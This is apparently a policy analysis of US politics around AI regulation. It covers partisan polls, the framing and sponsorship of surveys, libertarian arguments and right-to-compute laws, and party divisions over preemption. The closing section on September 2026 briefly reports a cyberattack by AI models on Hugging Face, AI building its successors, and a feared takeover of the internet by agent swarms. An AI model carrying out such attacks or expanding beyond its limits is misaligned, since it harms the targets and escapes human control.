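Ma and Miles (2025) tested how party endorsements affect public support, though on trade rather than AI. In two survey experiments, they randomly varied what they told respondents about the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support was significantly lower among people who learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. A Republican voter would receive both signals about an AI bill that Democrats sponsored and Trump opposed. The effect could be larger for AI than for trade, because voters have had less time to form opinions about AI, but experiments on trade can't establish its size.

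Framing can also change support for regulation without mentioning a party. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an online experiment that presented AI's effects on the environment as either positive or negative to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising technology that uses AI. Since a short message about one side effect changed opinions on regulation, an expensive advertising campaign against a particular bill might change them too.

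Politicians have not yet given voters very consistent cues about AI. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, attributes early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the lack of established party positions and settled coalitions. Voters are also less divided on AI than on older issues. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, the partisan gap was smaller on AI regulation than on immigration, inflation or the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, thinks the public is waiting to see what politicians do.

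There are signs that this is changing:

- In December 2025, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted more AI regulation, according to Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, a report for Navigator Research. By October 2026, the gap had grown from 4 points to 13, almost entirely because Democratic support rose.
- The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that by May 2026 Republicans had become more positive and Democrats much more negative.
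- In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that researchers expect AI to become part of existing party disputes over labour unions, corporate regulation and free markets. If that happens, Republican support for licensing is probably more at risk than support for liability, because licensing looks more like the federal regulation that the party usually opposes.

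It is less clear how far Republicans would follow Trump against a specific bill. *Trump and AI* found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president. Only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, while 42 percent were unsure and 18 percent disapproved. Twenty-eight percent thought he prioritised safety over innovation. Some Republicans who want safety first may therefore not know that they disagree with him, and a public fight over a bill would force them to choose between his position and their own.

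Republicans' views of AI improved after Trump held a summit with technology executives, but the summit may not have caused the change. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that Republicans viewed AI unfavourably by one point in September and favourably by 15 points in October. They had already viewed it favourably by 17 points in December 2025, so the September figure may have been a brief dip. Most Americans had also heard little or nothing about the summit, which limits how much it could have moved them.

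### Wording, sponsors and the party lead

Organisations that pay for polls choose which policies to test and which arguments to include. The AI Policy Institute's announcement of its January results quoted an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, calling for AI legislation "now". The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Republican Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. That result depends on which statements the institute picked, and it doesn't show whether voters were responding to the message or the speaker.

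Sponsorship doesn't explain the majority support for regulation in general, though. Navigator Research is run by Democratic pollsters with an advisory committee drawn largely from progressive groups, while critics often accuse Rasmussen Reports of favouring Republicans, yet their results are nearly the same. In Rasmussen's *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64 percent of likely voters think the government needs to regulate AI, two points below Navigator's October figure for more regulation. Only 26 percent wanted to leave AI to the free market.

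The choice of policy makes a much larger difference. Russell and colleagues report that in December 2025, Navigator tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres. One accepted construction but called for protecting consumers and the environment and making technology companies pay their share, and it beat the argument for building by 44 points. The other called for slowing or stopping construction and won by only 4 points. Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's polling, a temporary ban lost most of its support once respondents could choose safeguards instead.

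Wording probably also explains why pollsters disagreed in September 2026 about which party voters preferred on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that Republicans led by 42 percent to 40 in a New York Times/Siena poll. AI was the only issue where they led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports announced that Democrats had "a significant advantage on the issue". In the AP-NORC poll at the end of the month, the parties were almost tied and most people preferred neither.

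The table also includes two polls with a similar question. The last column covers everyone who didn't name a party, including people who were unsure.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Named neither party |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, September (Rothschild) | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | 23% | 21% | 56% |
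| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

When AP-NORC offered the answer that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, 39 percent chose it. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only if a respondent volunteered it, and 13 percent did. When a pollster doesn't offer an answer that favours neither party, people with weak preferences tend to pick a party, and their choices can decide which one leads.

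The same public could produce all of these results. Suppose that, of 100 people, 23 prefer the Democrats on AI, 21 prefer the Republicans and 56 have no preference. If a pollster presses the 56 to choose, and 17 pick the Democrats and 21 the Republicans, the totals are 40 to 42, as in the Times/Siena poll. If 19 pick the Democrats and 8 the Republicans, the totals are 42 to 29, as in the Quinnipiac poll. A small change in question order or in the week's news could push these people either way.

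Sampling also affects the results. The Republican lead in the Times/Siena poll was within the margin of error, so the parties could have been tied or Democrats slightly ahead. AP-NORC interviewed adults, while Rasmussen interviewed likely voters, who may differ from other adults. Some of the change may have been real, since AI leaders and the president were arguing publicly about a slowdown that month.

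None of these polls shows that many voters would leave their party over AI. But they suggest that either party could still win voters' trust on the subject, which gives both a reason to propose popular AI policies. An earlier NBC News poll, in March, found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI well, according to The Washington Times.

### Background checks for gun buyers

The Senate's vote on gun background checks in April 2013 shows that a policy can fail despite the support of a large majority of the public. Four months earlier, a gunman had killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About 90 percent of Americans, including most gun owners, told pollsters that they supported background checks for all gun buyers. An amendment to extend the checks to sales at gun shows and online received 54 votes to 46, but failed because it needed 60.

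Opponents cared more about the issue than supporters did. The National Rifle Association had millions of members, many of whom would vote against a senator over guns alone, while most supporters of the amendment had other priorities. Support was also weaker than the polls suggested. Washington voters approved similar rules in 2014 with about 59 percent, Nevada voters approved them in 2016 by less than one point, and Maine voters rejected them the same year. Congress tightened checks in 2022 after another school shooting, but only for buyers under 21.

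AI regulation has some political advantages over gun control. AI users have no comparable organisation whose members vote on that issue alone, and the leaders of some frontier companies have themselves called for a slowdown. The parties had been divided over guns for decades, whereas their voters still largely agree on AI rules. Navigator Research found that 56 percent of Americans used AI every week, and most of the frequent users in its survey wanted more regulation. But most gun owners also supported background checks, so approval from users doesn't prevent a determined minority of opponents from forming.

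In other respects, AI regulation has worse prospects than the 2013 amendment. Pollsters asked about background checks, which are a specific rule, while "more regulation" of AI could mean many different things. President Obama supported the amendment, whereas President Trump opposes slowing AI development. Four Republican senators voted for background checks in 2013. Four would be enough to end a filibuster of an AI bill in 2027 if all 56 Democrats supported it, but overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans.

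## What do libertarians object to, and which controls do they accept?

Libertarians believe that people should be free to do what they like with their own lives and property as long as they don't violate anyone else's rights, and that governments should do little beyond preventing force and fraud. Most of them oppose AI licensing, compute tracking and moratoriums. They usually accept liability for harm and prosecuting people who commit crimes with AI.

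### A small group with outsized influence

Estimates of how many Americans are libertarian depend on whether researchers ask about labels or views. The Public Religion Research Institute classified people by their views on security, economics and personal liberty. Its *Majority of Libertarians Do Not Identify as Part of the Tea Party* puts libertarians at 7 percent of the public, and Religion News Service (2013) reports that another 15 percent leaned libertarian in the same 2013 survey of 2,317 adults. Pew Research Center's *In search of libertarians* reports that 11 percent of Americans called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant, but that on many issues their views were close to everyone else's. About four in ten of them thought government regulation of business was necessary to protect the public. In *The Libertarian Vote* (2006), David Boaz and David Kirby of the Cato Institute,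 a libertarian think tank, counted about one voter in seven as libertarian. All these estimates are more than ten years old.

Few libertarians vote for the Libertarian Party, whose candidate won about 0.4 percent of the presidential vote in 2024. PRRI found that 45 percent of libertarians identified as Republicans and only 5 percent as Democrats. Libertarian opposition to an AI law would therefore mainly pressure Republicans, and the law would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto.

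Libertarians were also more likely than other Americans to have a college degree and to be in the highest income group, according to the Cato Institute's description of an older Pew study. Donors such as the industrialist Charles Koch fund think tanks that testify before Congress and lawyers who sue federal agencies. Lawyers from Koch-funded groups helped win *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That ruling makes it harder for a president to base AI licensing on an old law.

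Many people in the technology industry share libertarians' view of regulation but not their other views. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology founders and executives in 2017. Most favoured higher taxes on the rich and more social spending, but they were much more hostile to regulation than Democrats in general.

### What a regulator can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can gather the information needed to run an economy. Much of that information is about particular times and places, and is scattered among millions of people who never write it down. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone collecting it.

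An AI licensing agency would have a similar problem. It would have to predict how people will use a model, which uses will be dangerous, and what the public will lose by waiting. It would also need a threshold, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in Biden's order, which measures the size of a training run, not the model's danger. As training becomes more efficient, a model under the threshold can match an older one above it. Londono, a technology analyst at Cato, warned in the *Washington Examiner* against adopting rigid rules before people understand a technology's benefits. He also expects each round of rules to lead to harsher ones when more powerful models arrive.

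But prices reflect only what buyers and sellers care about. A company that subscribes to a model has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government could ban certain poisons or require precautions in their use. His argument is a good reason to doubt an agency's forecasts about untested models, but a much weaker objection to liability or disclosure. Courts look at harm that has already happened, and disclosure gives officials some of the knowledge they lack.

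### Licences and incumbents

Public choice theory applies economics to politics by assuming that officials, voters and companies all pursue their own interests. George Stigler used it in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) to explain why industries often welcome regulation. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to a few companies, while each customer loses too little to fight it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress abolished when it deregulated the airlines, admitted no new major carrier in forty years.

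Critics of AI licensing suspect the same motive in the frontier companies. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Even disclosure rules can favor large companies if compliance is expensive enough. California's A.B. 412 would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that this information often doesn't exist and that the burden would entrench the largest companies.

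Supporters of licensing answer that training a frontier model already costs so much that the price of a licence would hardly matter, and that a high threshold would exempt everyone else. This argument is convincing only while the threshold stays high and officials treat applicants equally. Incumbents that benefit from a licensing law would also help defend it, so the regulatory capture that libertarians fear could make the law last.

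### Permission as the default

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society should deal with most problems as they appear. A precautionary rule instead requires inventors to show first that their inventions are safe. Ronald Bailey of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, has mocked that rule as a command never to do anything for the first time.

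The argument for Thierer's default is that people notice the harm a product does, because its victims can complain, but nobody notices the medicines and businesses that a permit office prevented. Barkley and Chinault, who work at the pro-technology Abundance Institute, add that permit requirements affect individual researchers and entrepreneurs as well as large AI companies.

Dealing with problems as they appear works only if people survive them and can reverse the damage. Thierer concedes this, and his book allows precaution where harm is likely, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. His disagreement with supporters of licensing is therefore partly about evidence. Those supporters think warnings from AI researchers are enough to shift the burden of proof to developers, whereas the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) calls fears of an "AI apocalypse" highly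 speculative and recommends new rules only where existing law has failed. Cato's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) also argues that there are better ways to manage the risks than shutting down innovation.

### Code and weights as speech

Publishing a model's weights looks much like publishing a book. Federal appeals courts treated computer source code as expression in the Bernstein and Junger cases on encryption. If judges extended that reasoning to weights, a rule requiring permission to release them would be a prior restraint.

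The analogy between source code and model weights is weak in one respect, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Publishing weights mainly gives people a working tool, and courts sometimes let the government regulate what software does even when the code is partly expressive. A developer could reply that the government is often worried about the information a model gives people, such as instructions for making a weapon, which would make the rule a restriction on content.

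This argument is weaker against limits on training, which restrict the use of machines before there is anything to publish. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it burdened newspapers, and a developer could argue that AI depends on chips in the same way.

### Chip tracking and privacy

To enforce a limit on compute, officials need to know who owns large numbers of chips and roughly what the owners do with them. Libertarians object that this would require data-centre companies to watch their customers for the government. They also expect the monitoring to spread, as it did in banking. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure the Treasury set in 1972 and left unchanged for half a century while inflation brought in more ordinary customers. A compute threshold might also catch more people over time, because chips keep getting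 cheaper and more powerful. If regulators also lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, it would reach smaller companies sooner.

Frontier training currently takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in a small number of very large buildings. A register of those sites would not include personal laptops, and officials could check the amount of computing without reading customers' data. But if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to what a small business can afford, a limit on compute will either stop working or require the kind of surveillance that libertarians fear.

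### Government power and company power

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, describes its main provisions as an open-ended pause on advanced AI development, a new cabinet department to monitor the technology, and prison terms of up to 20 years. Thierer and Thielman also point to Sanders's earlier proposal for the public to take half of the leading AI companies. They see a contradiction in restricting an industry while relying on its profits to fund public programmes, and suspect the real aim is government control.

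The libertarian objection rests on the view that government is more dangerous than AI companies. A company can lose its customers to a competitor, and it can't arrest anyone. A government that controls the most capable models could use them for censorship, surveillance or war, with no domestic rival to stop it. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish frontier companies has few clear limits, and that this threatens constitutionally protected speech.

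Libertarians objected when the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw a model from the market in June 2026. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Thierer's objection to "politically unfavored actors" having to pull models on a Friday afternoon. He concluded that the administration's supposedly voluntary vetting of models was "not voluntary at all".

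The same episode supports a reply to the libertarians. The administration acted without a licensing law, so the lack of one didn't protect Anthropic. A statute that listed the grounds for an order, set deadlines and let companies appeal to a court might restrain a president more than the current uncertainty does. The comparison between companies and governments also assumes that companies remain ordinary businesses. Customers can leave a company they dislike, but a bystander can't opt out of an accident, and a company that controlled AI far more capable than people might not depend on customers.

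### Nozick on risk to other people

Catastrophic risk is the hardest case for all these objections, because the people in danger never agreed to it. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, includes a chapter on when people may forbid an act that only risks harming them.

Nozick thought individuals have rights that nobody may violate, even to produce a greater total benefit. But almost every act carries a small chance of injuring someone, so a ban on all risk would rule out driving and cooking. Letting people take any risk provided they pay for the damage also fails, because some victims die, some risk-takers can't pay, and people would live in fear even if they expected compensation.

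Nozick's solution was to let people ban a dangerous activity to protect themselves, provided they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. In his example, they may keep a driver with epilepsy off the road, but because driving is a normal and important part of life, they owe him something, such as help with the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to a person who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer whose unusual process endangers the neighbours, since neither is giving up something that everybody else is free to do.

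An invented example shows how this applies to frontier AI. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100$$

At $13 million per life, roughly the value that federal transport officials use, the expected damage is $1.3 billion, which a large company could pay. But if the accident happened, the damage would be $13 trillion, which no company or insurer could cover. The impossibility of compensating people afterward is one of Nozick's reasons for allowing a ban.

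Whether anyone deserves compensation for the ban depends on what it covers. Training a frontier model resembles the unusual manufacturing process, because only a few companies do it. A person who already runs an open-weight model for work is closer to the driver with epilepsy. On this reading, the public could limit larger training runs without paying the developers, but would owe compensation to people who lost a tool they use every day.

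Nozick never said how probable a harm must be before others may forbid the act. If the chance in the example were one in ten billion, his argument would give little support to a ban, and most of the dispute over AI risk is about how likely the harm is. Murray Rothbard, a more radical libertarian, argued that once fear and risk can justify prohibition, the state can forbid almost anything, and that force is legitimate only against a clear and immediate threat. A libertarian who agrees with Nozick and takes the warnings about AI seriously can support strict containment, but one who agrees with Rothbard could support it only if the threat were clear and immediate.

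### What libertarians accept

Liability is the control that fits libertarian principles best, since it makes people pay for violating others' rights but doesn't require them to get permission before they act. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended strict liability on these grounds in 1973. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Libertarians disagree about whether a developer should pay when a customer uses its model to commit a crime. Many would blame the criminal, as they would with a gun or a car. Liability for this kind of misuse is the form libertarians are most likely to dispute, but it had majority support in both parties in the AI Policy Institute's January poll.

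Libertarians accept prosecuting people who use AI to commit crimes. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, has an AI toolkit that includes bills against sexual deepfakes, which ALEC (2026) presents as protection from "tangible threats". Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* reports that the toolkit also cautions against broad licensing. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, similarly favours relying on existing legal doctrines and addressing actual harms. The Cato Institute noted that Trump's December 2025 order on AI let states keep enforcing laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud.

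Libertarians often want stricter rules for government use of AI than for private use, because the government can arrest people. Cato's analysts have long called for limits on police use of facial recognition. A law that paired safety rules for developers with limits on government surveillance might lose fewer libertarian votes than the safety rules would alone.

Libertarians usually accept federal AI legislation only if it preempts state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, reviews a frontier AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and says that a federal law could help consumers and industry if it replaced the various state laws. Thierer told a House committee that Congress should assert its authority over interstate commerce before conflicting state rules discourage investment. Preemption is an unusual position for people who normally want power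 to stay with the states, and it is unpopular with both parties' voters.

After the Democrats won Congress, Londono advised its new members to pass light-touch rules that deal with the main concerns, because Trump could veto anything heavier (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). The advice depends on who is president. Until January 2029, libertarians can hope for a mild federal law that overrides stricter state ones, but after that a Democratic president might sign a much stricter bill.

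### Libertarian-leaning supporters of safety rules

Some people with libertarian sympathies want more than this. Dean Ball, who worked at the market-oriented Mercatus Center and later helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, has supported transparency rules for frontier developers. He has also proposed letting government-licensed private bodies set safety standards. Developers could join the scheme in exchange for protection from some lawsuits, or stay out and face ordinary liability. This partly answers Hayek's objection, because private regulators could compete to find good rules, but they could also compete by being lenient.

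Elon Musk, who opposes much other regulation, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass S.B. 1047, which would have required safety precautions for the largest models, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and distrusts concentrated power, was open to the strictest control. In January 2025 he wrote that he would try liability first. If that proved too weak, he would consider cutting the world's available AI compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies reauthorised them every week. He designed the scheme so that any authorisation would apply to all the chips at once, which would prevent anyone from exempting a favoured company or country.

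These are prominent individuals, and no poll measures how many libertarians agree with them. But their views show that concern about concentrated power can lead a person to support very strict controls if they think the danger is serious enough.

### Right-to-compute laws

Libertarians and their allies have also tried to write their default into law, and Montana was the first state to do so. Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the bill, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). Republicans controlled both houses, but the James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank that supports the law, says the votes were strongly bipartisan.

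The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes and infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law. The term "computational resources" includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the act would cover a cap on training and a ban on running an open-weight model.

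The act lists four interests that count as compelling, and allows for others:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres, such as noise

Preventing a catastrophe isn't on the list, though a court would probably accept it as compelling. The state would then have to prove that its rule was necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* presents this shift in the burden of proof as the purpose of such laws.

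The same Montana act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account. Zolnikov's bill originally required the ability to shut such systems down, but legislators replaced that with the milder written policy. An early draft, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), also limited compelling interests to "public health or safety", and the final version is broader.

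Montana's law is less of an obstacle to strict containment than its name suggests. It applies only to state and local government, so a federal licensing rule would still apply in Montana. It is also an ordinary statute that a later legislature can amend or override, so in practice it mainly restricts cities, counties and state agencies.

ALEC turned the Montana law into a model for other states, the *Right to Compute Act*, which has the same test and the same four interests but omits the duty to write a risk policy. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* expected the model to produce more bills. It quotes Thierer, who says he has argued for a right to compute in a broad sense for 34 years but didn't write the Montana bill.

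Legislators in several states have proposed right-to-compute bills, but with little success by the spring of 2026. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counts five as of late April, two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* says South Dakota has also considered one. The center opposes these bills. One of its lawyers, Leslie Zellers, told Route Fifty in *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) that a right to compute ends where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate, such as protecting children or older people from scams.

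Even New Hampshire, whose motto is "Live Free or Die", didn't enact a right to compute. A proposed amendment to the state constitution, which would have bound future legislatures, failed. An ordinary bill did better at first, and FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* records a 15–0 committee vote and approval by the full House in March 2026. But the bill didn't become law, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent for further study after the Senate took it up in May.

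## Where do the two parties divide over AI, and where do they divide internally?

Democratic leaders in Congress generally want binding federal rules for frontier AI, while President Trump and most Republican leaders want companies to regulate themselves. Each party is also divided internally over how strict federal rules should be and whether states may write their own. These internal disagreements will largely decide what can pass, since almost any AI bill needs votes from both parties in the Senate.

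### Republicans

The Republicans closest to the technology industry want light federal rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, wanted a single national framework in place of state laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until the Democrats take over in January, has proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations. House Speaker Mike Johnson says the companies can police themselves. All of them argue that heavy regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China.

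Populists and social conservatives see the same companies as a threat to workers and children, but disagree on a remedy. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants mandatory government testing before release, which would let companies keep building more capable models. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has focused on defending states' right to pass their own protections.

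China hawks, such as Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, mainly want to keep advanced AI chips from China. This has put them at odds with the chip designer Nvidia and sometimes with Trump, who has allowed some sales. Their reasoning supports strict export controls and strict measures against the theft of model weights, but it also supports building American models as fast as possible. They would probably reject a domestic moratorium unless China accepted the same terms.

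Republican voters divide somewhat differently from these politicians. In a poll Politico published in May 2026, only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Among Trump voters outside his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, 54 percent put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China develops faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent for safety and 42 percent for speed.

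The movement's supporters are not the more cautious group, even though Bannon is one of its best-known figures. They may be following Trump's lead on AI instead of Bannon's. If so, populist politicians who defy the president over an AI bill could get less support from their own voters than they expect.

### Democrats

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants the strictest controls, including the pause and the ban on superintelligence in his September bill. He sees AI partly as a struggle between workers and the owners of a few very rich companies. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he has also declared a national emergency over AI. Opponents of monopoly share his distrust of the companies but often prefer other remedies. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, for example, wants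 the Senate to consider an antitrust bill aimed at the largest online platforms, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

A larger group wants a federal safety standard that would let development continue. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia proposed in 2023 that developers disclose more about their training data and testing. Representative Ted Lieu of California wants powerful models to have a "kill switch". Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

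These Democrats disagree about how much to concede for Republican support. Trahan's bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that some Democrats and safety advocates oppose. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington says she won't accept preemption if the federal standard is too weak. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one wing of the party seeking compromise and another seeking sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft.

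Democrats close to the AI industry are most visible in California. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, and seven other House Democrats from the state asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto S.B. 1047, an AI safety bill. Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a proposal in Congress to halt state AI laws.

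Some Democrats don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants to race China but regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aircraft, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). In a November letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and called for promoting open-source innovation. He might therefore support one form of strict containment, a ban on this research, but oppose another, limits on open-weight release.

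### The fight over preemption

The dispute over state AI laws is the best evidence of how these factions behave, because members had to take sides on an actual proposal. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending package. The budget bill helped the halt's supporters because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. To meet the Senate's rules for such bills, Cruz rewrote the halt as a condition on federal broadband money.

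Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the halt. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said the halt would override her state's laws, which include a 2024 act that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She briefly accepted a five-year version from Cruz, then abandoned it and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the halt. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

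That tally overstates the opposition to the halt. Cruz himself voted for the amendment to remove it once he had clearly lost, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted for removal, only four Republicans were needed for a majority.

Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill later that year but dropped the idea. In December 2025, Trump then signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. Trump acknowledged in the order that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) points out.

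Techdirt also sees a risk for conservatives in the administration's legal strategy. The task force could argue that a state AI law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. If courts agreed, companies could use the same argument against state laws on social media and age verification, many of which Republican legislatures passed.

The White House also opposed bills from state Republicans. In Utah, it told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill with transparency requirements. The sponsor, Republican representative Doug Fiefia, told Politico that it was disappointing to see "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discourage states from dealing with their own problems. In Florida, DeSantis promoted an AI "bill of rights" despite Trump's campaign against state laws. Republican officials were therefore willing to defy Trump on AI, though neither bill became law.

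### Why federalism joined conservatives to Democrats

Many conservatives defend the states' share of power on principle, and here they also had state laws of their own to protect. Democrats had a more immediate reason to defend it. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress in 2025, so Democrats could pass AI rules without Republican consent only in state legislatures.

The two groups agreed on who should regulate AI but not on how. Such an alliance can block a bill much more easily than it can pass one. It could even split if Democrats proposed a strict federal law, because a conservative who defended Tennessee's right to regulate AI might also defend its right not to.

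Federalism seems to matter less to voters than to state officials. In Politico's poll, Trump voters preferred federal AI regulations to state ones by 59 percent to 24, and Harris voters did by 51 percent to 27. The AI Policy Institute found that voters in both parties wanted states to be free to regulate until Congress acts. The two results are compatible if people want federal rules but don't want Congress to remove state protections without replacing them.

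Blackburn made nearly the same argument in 2025, when she said that Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed a national law. Her position would allow a bargain in which Republicans get preemption and Democrats get a federal safety standard. Democrats would give up stricter state laws. If opponents later weakened the federal standard, or an administration declined to enforce it, the states could not step in unless Congress let them.

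### September 2026

The argument over preemption was mostly about who should regulate AI. In September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies turned attention to whether development was moving too fast. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, citing AI's growing ability to build its successors and a July cyberattack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet".

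Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked for government help with international coordination but did not endorse a domestic licensing law in his statement.

On Monday, September 14, Trump replied that the issue was a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about. He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance was more measured, saying that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but that companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Many libertarians share that suspicion.

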